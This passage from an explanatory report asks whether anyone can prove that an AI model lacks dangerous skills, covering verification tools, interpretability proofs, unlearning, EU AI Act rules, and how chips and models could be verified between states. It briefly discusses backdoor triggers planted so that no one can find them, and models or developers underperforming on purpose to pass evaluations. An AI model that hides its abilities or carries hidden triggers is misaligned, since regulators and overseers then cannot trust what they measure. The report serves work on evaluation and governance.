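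This limit is correct but higher than the true maximum of 12, because no single input makes both $h_1$ and $h_2$ as large as possible. The tool can lower the limit to 15 by splitting the range of $x_1$ in half and treating each half separately. Splitting it into quarters gives 13.5. This method is called branch and bound, and with enough splits it gets as close to 12 as anyone wants. With two inputs it takes only a few splits, but with thousands of inputs there can be too many pieces to check.

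*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes what the leading verification tools now attempt. The competition had 30 sets of problems, including networks for avoiding aircraft collisions and classifying malware. One set uses transformer-based image classifiers. The tool has to prove that a picture keeps its label if each of its 3,072 colour values changes by at most one part in 255. Such a proof can cover about 10¹⁴⁶⁵ different pictures, so a huge number of inputs does not by itself make a proof impossible.

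But all of those pictures look the same to a person. Dangerous prompts may have nothing in common, and no one knows how to describe them all as small changes to one prompt. The networks are also far smaller than leading language models. The two transformers have at most 76,000 parameters and three layers, because the organisers of that set of problems shrank them to make verification feasible. One image classifier in the competition has 138 million parameters.

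Rounding is also a problem, because many tools analyze a network as if its arithmetic were exact, while the real network runs on rounded numbers. Ladner and colleagues had to specify the software version and a tolerance for checking claimed counterexamples, and they accept that borderline cases may still depend on numerical details. A certificate about a real model would have to state which arithmetic it covers.

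### Turning an explanation into a proof

Understanding how a network works might make a much shorter proof possible. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a network's weights to try to reconstruct the method it has learned. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) turned such reconstructions into proofs of performance for a very small transformer whose task is to return the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63.

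There are $64^4$ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so a computer can try them all in about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations. This gives the exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92% over 151 models that Gross and colleagues trained from different random seeds.

By examining the weights, they found that the model pays more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so a number that is 5 larger than another gets about 480 times as much. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

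One of the proofs uses the model's structure to avoid checking every input. For the input 12, 50, 31, 7, it checks simpler inputs with the same largest and last numbers and at most one other number, such as 12, 50, 12, 7 and 31, 50, 31, 7. If the model gets all of these right, a mathematical argument shows that it also gets 12, 50, 31, 7 right. The proof takes about $2^{25}$ operations, around four million times fewer than checking every input, and guarantees an average accuracy of at least 95.3%.

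Shorter proofs rely more on the explanation. They replace the model's table of attention scores with a simple pattern that depends only on the size of a number, then assume that everything the pattern leaves out lowers accuracy as much as possible. One proof of this kind needs about $2^{22}$ operations and guarantees an average accuracy of 67.5%. Some versions guarantee less than 0.001%, although the model is nearly perfect.

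These proofs fit well with zero-knowledge methods. Each combines a calculation on the weights with a public argument that the result is no higher than the true accuracy for any model of this design. A developer could run the calculation on committed weights inside a proof circuit and reveal only the result, 95.3%. Anyone who checked the proof and the public argument would then know that the secret model is at least that accurate, without running a benchmark. The scoring rule can be any exact measure, so a score that counts failures would give an upper limit on the success rate. That limit would still cover only a stated distribution of inputs, not the best prompt anyone could find.

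The main obstacle to using this on larger models is that small errors build up from layer to layer. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) extends the method and bounds the error $\varepsilon_l$ after layer $l$ by

$$\varepsilon_l\ \le\ K\varepsilon_{l-1}+\delta_l$$

where $\delta_l$ is the new error at that layer and $K$ is the most that the layer can magnify an old one. If $K$ is 2 and every layer adds an error of 0.001, the limit after 30 layers is more than a million. In the real model most of these errors may cancel out, but the proof can't assume so unless someone has found out why they do.

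The extension is meant to work without a person explaining each model by hand. It uses a crosscoder, a program trained to describe the activity of many layers at once as a combination of recurring patterns. In experiments on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the method gave useful limits for individual parts of a layer but none for the whole model. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses verification tools to find a small part of a network that provably behaves like the whole over a range of inputs, but its experiments are on image models. No published compact proof comes close to covering any skill of a modern chatbot.

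### The programme for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want much stronger guarantees, but they don't expect to get them by reading a finished chatbot's weights. They propose combining a mathematical model of the world, a safety specification that defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that proves an AI system meets the specification in that model. The AI may be impossible to interpret, as long as the verifier can check its outputs.

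For example, a language model could translate a program from C into Rust. A verifier would then check that both versions do the same thing and that the new one has no security flaws of specified kinds. Nobody needs to know how the model produced the translation. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A proof about such a machine may be much easier than one about a language model, and the machine would protect against people seeking these pathogens whichever model they asked for help, as long as they had no other way to make the DNA.

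Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complicated to model by arguing that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most 0.01% at each step, a guarantee over 1,000 steps holds with probability at least about 90%. They also argue that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a written model at least makes them visible. Their answer works well for a self-driving car or a power station, but less well for a general assistant, because the model of the world would have to include what millions of users might do with the assistant's advice.

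Proofs may also come to need less human labor. Dalrymple and colleagues propose training AI systems on mathematics so that they can do much of the specialist work. There is some early evidence for this in the 2026 verification competition, where the second-place tool, Vibecheck, was built in two months with Claude Code.

The programme offers a way to build safe systems, not a way to measure capability. A verifier that blocks unsafe outputs protects people who use the whole system, but it doesn't limit what the weights themselves can do. Someone who steals the weights can run them without the verifier.

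### Predicting ability from weights and activity

Predictions would be useful even without proofs. In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020), Unterthiner and colleagues released 120,000 image classifiers and tried to predict each one's accuracy from its weights, without running it on any images. Simple statistics of the weights explained more than 98% of the variation in accuracy. If accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the typical error would be about 1.4 points. The predictions also helped rank networks trained on a dataset that was new to the predictor.

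This shows that weights can contain readable information about ability. However, the networks were small, with four layers according to *A Case for Dataset Specific Profiling* (2022), and the researchers could measure every network's accuracy by running it on test images. Predicting skill at planning attacks in the same way would require many language models whose true skill was already known. If the labels came from ordinary tests, the predictor would learn to predict test scores and would miss whatever the tests had missed. There are also far fewer large language models than small image classifiers, and a model trained with a new method may not resemble any existing language model.

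A probe looks at the model's internal activity instead. As the model reads a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers $a$, perhaps 4,096 of them. A simple probe calculates

$$p=w\cdot a+b$$

and reports that a feature is present if $p$ is above zero. Researchers find $w$ and $b$ from examples that they have already labelled, such as texts that do or don't discuss growing viruses. They have to check the probe on new examples, because with 4,096 adjustable numbers it can usually match any labels on 1,000 examples, even random ones.

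A working probe shows that the model contains the information, but not that the model can use it. A model may distinguish correct laboratory methods from incorrect ones and still be unable to plan an experiment. A probe for ability would need labelled cases in which the model could do a task but failed to show it, and researchers have such cases mainly when they have hidden the skill themselves. Srivastava's formula for tests with internal access depends on the probe's accuracy, so it can't replace these labels.

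### Knowledge that remains after unlearning

Developers sometimes use a process called unlearning to try to make a finished model forget dangerous material. Afterward, the model may score close to chance on questions about the material, and the developer could prove that score. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether the knowledge was really gone. They fine-tuned models on some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to have removed, then asked about others that nobody could guess from those.

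The models recovered 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning. Since the fine-tuning hadn't included the answers, the information must still have been in the weights. If a model had answered 75% of the questions correctly before unlearning, the same recovery would bring it back to 66%, regardless of the score certified after unlearning.

Deeb and Roger's results also suggest that facts researchers have only just taught a model are easier to remove than those it learned during its original training. Testing an unlearning method on such new facts would therefore make it look more reliable than it is.

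*K-Bench* (2026), a newer benchmark of thirteen unlearning methods, criticises methods that change the weights for assuming that a model's answers to test questions show how much it still knows. Other methods leave the weights unchanged and filter or alter what happens while the model runs, which may hide the knowledge without removing it. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data avoids this problem, but a model could still work something out from other sources.

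These results partly support the idea of reading capabilities from the weights. The weights, a fixed list of numbers, still contained the knowledge when the model's answers no longer showed it. But Deeb and Roger found it by training the model and asking it questions, because nobody had a way to read it directly from the weights.

### When a developer hides something on purpose

A dishonest developer could deliberately make the weights hard to read. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a malicious trainer can give a classifier a secret trigger that nobody can find by querying it. They also prove that, for certain methods that learn from random features, the trigger can stay hidden even from someone who has the weights and the training data. Both results rely on standard cryptographic assumptions.

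The stronger result, about people who can see the weights, doesn't cover the way developers train large language models. It also concerns deliberate sabotage, so it isn't evidence that ordinary training hides anything in this way. But it matters for proofs of training, because the trainer can follow the prescribed method on the prescribed data and tamper only with the random numbers. So the developer shouldn't have sole control over the seed for a training run, just as it shouldn't choose the seed for a test.

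### Which obstacles could disappear?

Better inspection methods will not remove all of these difficulties. What people should count as dangerous cannot be calculated from the weights, although experts can write good definitions for narrow skills. Inspectors also cannot determine from the weights alone what a model could do with outside tools or a skilled partner. If the cryptographic assumptions hold, some deliberately hidden triggers will escape every practical inspection.

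The worst-case theorems are also permanent, but they imply little about ordinary models. Scheduling and chip-design problems are extremely hard in the worst case, yet computers routinely solve the ones that arise in practice, because those have structure that makes them easier. Trained language models might have such structure too. The proofs for the small transformer were short because Gross and colleagues had found out how it worked, but nobody has a comparable explanation of a large model.

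That is a gap in present knowledge, as are the compounding errors and the shortage of models with known abilities. A useful proved limit on how well a complete language model performs, even a small one that writes children's stories, would be a sign of real progress. An upper limit on a frontier model's dangerous skills would require much more, because it would have to hold for every prompt, tool and round of further training within the budget.

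## What do laws, developers and proposed agreements check instead?

Regulators and developers have to decide now which models need safeguards, even though no one can yet read dangerous skills from a model's weights. They have found ways to decide without a proof that a skill is absent.

### A presumption that the developer must rebut

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer has extra duties if its general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, lists the main ones: notifying the Commission, evaluating the model, reducing its risks, reporting serious incidents and ensuring cybersecurity.

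Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model falls into this class if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and doesn't have to show that the model can do anything dangerous.

The developer can try to rebut the presumption. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that the model will meet it. With the notification, it may argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the classification stands. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains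 that the developer must base its case on the model's capabilities.

A developer that wants to avoid the extra duties therefore has to argue that its model lacks dangerous capabilities. Cryptographic proofs of low benchmark scores would help only if the Commission suspected the developer of misreporting them. If the Commission isn't convinced that the tests were good enough, the developer keeps the extra duties but can leave the model on the market. The law can tolerate some mistakes about harmless models because they only create extra work for developers.

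Compute suits a presumption because outsiders can check it. Erben and colleagues describe two ways to measure it, one based on the hardware and one on the model's parameters. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion word pieces. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter and word piece gives

$$6\times 10^{11}\times 1.7\times 10^{13}\approx 1.02\times 10^{25}$$

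If the developer used 10,000 chips for 30 days, and each chip could do 10¹⁵ operations a second but averaged 40% of that, the hardware gives

$$10^{4}\times 10^{15}\times 0.4\times 2.59\times 10^{6}\approx 1.04\times 10^{25}$$

The two figures agree closely. They would disagree if a developer reported too few parameters, unless it also understated its chip use. A company that rents out computing power could check the hardware figure without seeing the model.

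However, Erben and colleagues warn that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened. They advise using a compute threshold only to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer scrutiny, not to track a fixed level of ability over time. The Act accounts for some of this change in Article 51, which requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. In the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, the threshold was still 10²⁵.

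### Models below the threshold

Some models below the threshold may also be risky. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives reach, scalability and scaffolding as possible reasons, none of which a compute count measures. A small model could become a concern because millions of people use it, or because somebody builds much better scaffolding for it.

The Commission can therefore designate a model as posing systemic risk regardless of its training compute, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces the criteria, which include the model's number of parameters, the size or quality of its training data, its compute, and the kinds of input and output it handles. The annex also lists the model's benchmark results, its autonomy, the tools it can use, and how many business and individual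 users it has.

A proof could support several of these entries. Parameter counts follow directly from the committed weights, and a benchmark score is the result of a computation. The number of users, however, comes from business records and is unrelated to the weights. The annex also gives no formula for combining the criteria into a verdict, so the Commission would still have to make a judgement even if a developer proved every number.

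A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but only with new, detailed and objective reasons. This makes it harder to get a designation lifted by repeatedly submitting the same low scores. The Act sets no expiry date for decisions in a developer's favour, although the Commission can designate a model later if new evidence appears.

### Access to the model instead of a proof

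From 2 August 2026, the Commission can also test models itself, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*. The European Commission's *Article 92* says its AI Office may evaluate a model either to judge compliance when the developer's documents are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts, and a developer that refuses access faces a fine.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets evaluators request access to the model's weights, its source code and the servers that host it, as well as the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. Evaluators can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and the developer must remove technical limits that would materially impede the evaluation.

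With this much access, evaluators can study failed attempts and change their methods, which they couldn't do if they had only a certificate of a single score. The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logging, so that the developer can't see the evaluators' questions and train its next model on them.

The developer has to give up some secrecy, because the inspector may hold the model's weights. The experts must keep what they learn confidential, and the Commission checks whether they have had business ties with the developer in at least the previous 12 months. A company that wants to sell its model in Europe may have to accept such an inspection, but the United States and China are unlikely to give each other the same access to their most sensitive models.

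The regulation does not specify how hard evaluators must search. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, which developers can follow to show compliance, comes closer. Developers that sign it agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation when they test for systemic risks, including adjusting how much computation the model uses for each answer, giving it scaffolds and tools, and fine-tuning it. The elicitation should at least match what relevant attackers could manage and how people are expected to use the model. The code also requires a safety margin to allow for possible under-elicitation.

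These duties fit the definition of capability within a budget, because the developer has to choose an attacker and search at least as hard as that attacker would. No proof about the model can show whether the developer's methods were state of the art, because that depends on what other researchers had discovered by then.

In urgent cases with a risk of serious damage, the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before a full investigation. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding that the developer broke the rules, meaning that the evidence looks sufficient at first sight.

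### Decisions that developers take under doubt

Developers have faced the same problem in their own safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. For biology, High means roughly that a model could give a novice meaningful help with creating a known biological or chemical threat. In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and operates a virtual computer. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system had reached the High level for biology, but treated it as High as a precaution and turned on the corresponding safeguards.

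In August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. That level covers, for example, a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. In September, the company formally rated Astra as Critical.

Anthropic made a similar decision in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections than it had used before. It had not established that the model needed them, but its tests could no longer clearly rule out that need as they had for earlier models. It did conclude from its tests that the model did not need the next level up, ASL-4.

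The second conclusion is easier to defend because the model was further from the higher level. A student who nearly passes a first-year exam might pass it after a better night's sleep, but sleep would not be enough to pass the final-year exam. The distance between a score and a danger level is useful evidence if the evaluators have some idea how far better elicitation could raise the score.

A simple calculation shows why a precautionary rating can make sense without proof. Let $q$ be the probability that a model is dangerous after testing, $L$ the expected harm from releasing a dangerous model without safeguards, and $c$ the cost of the safeguards. If the safeguards would prevent all the harm, they are worth their cost when

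$$qL>c,\qquad\text{or}\qquad q>\frac{c}{L}$$

If the safeguards cost $10 million and the harm would cost $1 billion, the safeguards are worthwhile when $q$ is above 1%. If the probability was 20% before testing, a low score on a test that misses only 5% of dangerous models would still leave $q$ slightly above 1%.

Precaution has drawbacks that this calculation leaves out. Safeguards against biological misuse can block legitimate biologists. If every new model gets the same precautionary rating, people can't use the rating to tell which models are more dangerous. The developer also chooses its own thresholds and can revise them when they become inconvenient, and neither a regulator nor a rival company has the power to prevent this.

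### Counting chips between rival states

States that don't trust each other need checks that work even if one of them tries to cheat. One reason to focus on chips is that their number is limited. *Verification for International AI Governance* points out that it is easier to show that a state has no hidden supply of an input when the total quantity is known and finite, as with computing power. The amount a state could be hiding shrinks as it accounts for more of the total.

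For example, suppose a state declares 100,000 chips, each averaging 4·10¹⁴ operations a second. In 90 days they can perform at most about 3.1·10²⁶ operations. If inspectors confirm what the chips were doing for 97% of that time, the remaining 3% is enough for about 9.3·10²⁴ operations. The inspectors can then conclude that these chips didn't carry out a secret training run above 10²⁵ FLOP in that period, without examining every program that might have run in the gaps.

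Elicitation has no similar total, because nobody knows how many prompts, tools and training methods exist. An evaluator who has tried 1,000 of them can't calculate how many remain. This is why inspectors can establish that no large training run took place, but not that a model has no dangerous skills.

The count is only as accurate as the declaration of chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides the problem into four checks. Inspectors would verify that declared training runs and uses took place as described, that the declared models and data have the required properties, that nobody used declared chips for undeclared work, and that there are no large hidden collections of chips. A state that wants to cheat will try to evade the weakest check, so the system is about as strong as that check.

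They propose up to six largely independent layers of evidence for these checks. One uses security features built into the chips. Two use external devices, one to intercept the data that chips exchange and the other to measure signals such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence agencies. If three independent layers each missed a violation 40% of the time, all three would miss it only 6.4% of the time.

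These layers can make it very hard to fake a test result, but they can't improve the test itself. Baker and colleagues recognise this limit. Their report covers compliance with technical rules, and they leave it to separate work to determine whether a score below some level addresses the danger.

### What the proposals do with test results

An honest test is useless if the state then deploys a different model. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose using trusted hardware to fingerprint the model's weights and code during the test and again in use, so that an inspector could compare the two. They consider secure, authentic testing "nearly solved in theory" for basic evaluations, but doubt that existing chips could withstand attacks by a determined state. When they wrote, the sealed mode on Nvidia's H100 chip worked only for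 models that fit on a single chip.

Developers often change a model between an outside test and its release, so the fingerprints of the two versions would not match. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a secure record of every change, so that an inspector could confirm that the released model differs only slightly from the tested one. This would work for minor corrections. But fine-tuning that adds relatively few numbers to a model can bring out a skill, so a small change in the weights does not guarantee a small change in what the model can do.

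The tests also need protection. *Verification for International AI Governance* gives the example of a state that tests whether its rival's model recognises a particular camouflage pattern. The answer could reveal a weakness in the rival's military. The rival would want to inspect the questions first, but a developer that has seen them can prepare its model. Baker and colleagues suggest releasing only a little information from the test, such as "pass" or "fail". That protects the rival's secrets, but it also stops the evaluator from learning why the model failed and trying a better method.

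The two states could possibly get around this by building an AI evaluator together. Scher and Thiergart imagine an "evaluations bot" that both sides trust to fine-tune a model and run repeated experiments on it inside a sealed data centre. The bot could study each failure, change its approach as a human expert would, and report only its conclusion. This is the most promising idea in these proposals for getting a real search without exposing the model. It would only work if the bot were competent and neither state could plant a weakness in it that makes it overlook certain skills.

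The three reports differ most in how much they expect from test results:

| Report | What inspectors would verify | How it treats test results |
|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues (2025) | large-scale use of chips, and rules on the models, data and code involved | inspectors can check agreed tests, but choosing good ones is a separate problem |
| *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) | five families of agreement, from sharing knowledge to regulating data centres | a lower limit on what the model can do |
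| Scher and Thiergart (2024) | the location of chips, the absence of large training runs, and the authenticity of tests | authentic results are within reach, but full elicitation may not be |

Scher and Thiergart estimate that it would take one to five years to develop a way to show that evaluators had sufficiently elicited a model's capabilities, even if the developer or the model was trying to underperform. They add that this may be impossible for advanced enough systems. They also suggest that states watch each other's economies and armed forces for signs of AI much stronger than the tested models, which could expose a secret model in wide use. They concede that this monitoring works poorly for cyber operations and AI development, two of the uses that would worry a rival most.

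*Verification for International AI Governance* treats evaluation results as a lower limit on a model's abilities because users often keep discovering new ones for months after its release. It suggests that inspectors could reduce the risk of missing abilities by running small experiments with a developer's training code, estimating how its models improve with scale, and becoming suspicious if the large model scored far below the trend. It also suggests that states could cap the size of models somewhat below the smallest that might be a serious threat. A model's size would be much easier to check than its capabilities, but choosing the cap requires forecasting what smaller models will be able to do as methods improve.

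None of these schemes is ready for use. *Verification for International AI Governance* estimates that states couldn't verify compliance with rules on data-centre computations today but could after five years of serious effort. A crash programme might cover a few important data centres in about a year. The paper uses deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including rapid progress in algorithms.

Baker and colleagues also doubt that limits can be permanent. As chips get cheaper and training methods improve, people with too little computing power for inspectors to notice can reach a given level of capability. They suggest that verification can at best cover the most advanced models, which gives governments time to prepare defences before the same abilities spread.

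### Proving that dangerous material was left out

If no one can prove that a model lacks a skill, a developer might instead prove that the training data left out the material needed to learn it. This is much closer to something a proof can establish, because the training data is a fixed list of texts. The developer can commit to the list before training, and a program can check each text.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether leaving material out of the training data works. They filtered out texts relevant to biological weapons, using a list of terms to flag suspicious documents and then a classifier to choose which of those to remove. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the filtered data and compared them with a model trained on the unfiltered data.

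Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the removed subjects, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore this knowledge by fine-tuning the models on text related to biological threats. The models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million word pieces. Earlier methods, which try to suppress knowledge in a finished model, had often failed within a few dozen steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as long as the best earlier method in the comparison.

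An attacker can often undo unlearning quickly because the facts may still be in the weights, as Deeb and Roger found. A model trained on filtered data has to learn them from scratch, which takes much more text and computation. Filtering therefore reduces the capability an attacker can reach on a given budget.

But the filtered models could still use dangerous information placed in the prompt, for example by a search tool. A model whose weights contain nothing about a certain pathogen could read a paper about it and help the user apply the paper's method. The experiment is therefore good evidence about what the weights contain, but much weaker evidence about what the equipped model $M_e$ can do. O'Brien and colleagues recommend filtering as one of several layers of defence.

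Their results also come from models far smaller than the most advanced ones, and they measured knowledge with test questions, which are a proxy for the real danger. A larger model might work out the missing facts from ordinary biology. Filtering seems better suited to some dangers than others. A virologist can identify specialised texts that most users will never need, but a model needs much of the same knowledge for hacking as for ordinary programming.

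Proving that a developer applied the filter is also hard. If an auditor checks 1,000 random texts and finds no flagged material, up to about 0.3% of the texts in the dataset may still contain some. In a dataset of 500 billion word pieces with texts of equal length, that is 1.5 billion word pieces, five times as many as O'Brien and colleagues used in their longest attack. To lower that limit to the 300 million used in the attack, the auditor would have to check about 5,000 texts and find no flagged material in any of them.

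Checking every text would remove this uncertainty, but doing so with cryptographic proofs would take an enormous amount of computation. At the 142 seconds per proof that South and colleagues needed for a network with about a million parameters, 500 million documents would take about 2,250 machine-years, and a good text classifier is much larger, so its proofs would take longer. Running the filter inside trusted hardware would take far less computation. The developer could also apply the list of terms first, which takes little computation, so that fewer documents need the classifier, but the proof would have to cover the list too.

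Baker and colleagues describe a similar limit. Their proposals cover a rule about 90% of a frontier model's training data, but may not cover a rule about all of it, because a developer could break that rule with a small amount of computing. The developer could train a model on clean data in a monitored data centre, then train it further on the excluded material using a few chips elsewhere. The certificate wouldn't apply to the new weights, but people could still use them.

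Training on text written by other models causes a further problem, because a larger model's outputs can carry over knowledge from data that the filter never screened. *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that tracking the origin of all such text would probably be infeasible. The classifier can still check the outputs, but it may miss dangerous knowledge spread across many harmless-looking answers.

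### A specimen certificate

A useful certificate would state exactly what the evaluators did, so that readers can see how much judgement the conclusion needs. The invented example below covers a model's ability to break into computers. Its evaluators test the model on short steps that an expert finds easy, because failing these is stronger evidence of inability than failing a complete attack.

| Line | Entry | What a proof can back |
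|---|---|---|
| Model | fingerprint of the weights, published on 1 March 2027 | every test used these weights or copies fine-tuned from them |
| Tasks | 300 tasks, drawn after that date from a secret pool of 5,000; each takes an expert about ten minutes | the draw was random and came from the committed pool, but not that the pool resembles real attacks |
| Scoring | a task counts as solved if a checking program confirms success in any of 20 attempts | the program gave these results, but not that it recognises every dangerous success |
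| Elicitation | a basic harness, the best public harness, and fine-tuning on 500 expert demonstrations | the developer ran these three procedures, but not that better ones don't exist |
| Budget | $1 million and 12 weeks | the amount of computation, but not salaries or working hours |
| Result | no tasks solved with any procedure | the count |
| Statistical limit | each procedure would solve fewer than 1.4% of tasks from this pool | the calculation |
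| Quality of the search | the same team found a planted skill in 20 of 20 test copies | the copies and the answer key didn't change, but not that natural skills are as easy to find |
| Dates | tests ended on 31 May 2027; the certificate expires on 30 November 2027 | the order of the commitments, with a public timestamp, but not that six months is a sensible period |
| Conclusion | an attacker with this budget is unlikely to get useful help with these steps | nothing; the evaluators sign it as their judgement |

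The limit of 1.4% comes from three sets of 300 failures. For a single procedure, the limit would be about 1%. To have 95% confidence in all three limits at once, the evaluators allow a third of the 5% error for each:

$$1-\left(\frac{0.05}{3}\right)^{1/300}\approx 0.0136$$

This assumes that the tasks are independent draws from the pool.

Today, most entries in the third column would have to come from trusted hardware rather than a zero-knowledge proof, because the tests require so much computation. They involve up to 18,000 attempts (20 tries at each of 300 tasks, under three procedures), and the model may write thousands of word pieces in each.

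People can sign the lines of a certificate that no computation covers. An accountant could sign the budget, and a panel of security experts could sign a statement that the pool resembles the steps in recent attacks. The signatures would show who made each judgement, so a regulator could question that person or compare their past judgements with what happened later. A certificate for biology could add a line about filtered training data. That line would have to name the filter, the share of the texts it checked and the later rounds of training it covered.

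A certificate needs more than a fixed expiry date. OpenAI published much better settings for GPT-5.6 Sol twenty days after the model's first score on ARC-AGI-3, so a certificate that lasts six months could be out of date for most of that time. The parties could agree that it also lapses if a new harness raises a comparable model's score on a named public benchmark by more than 10 points. A proof could confirm the increase, but the parties would have to choose the benchmark and the comparable model in advance.
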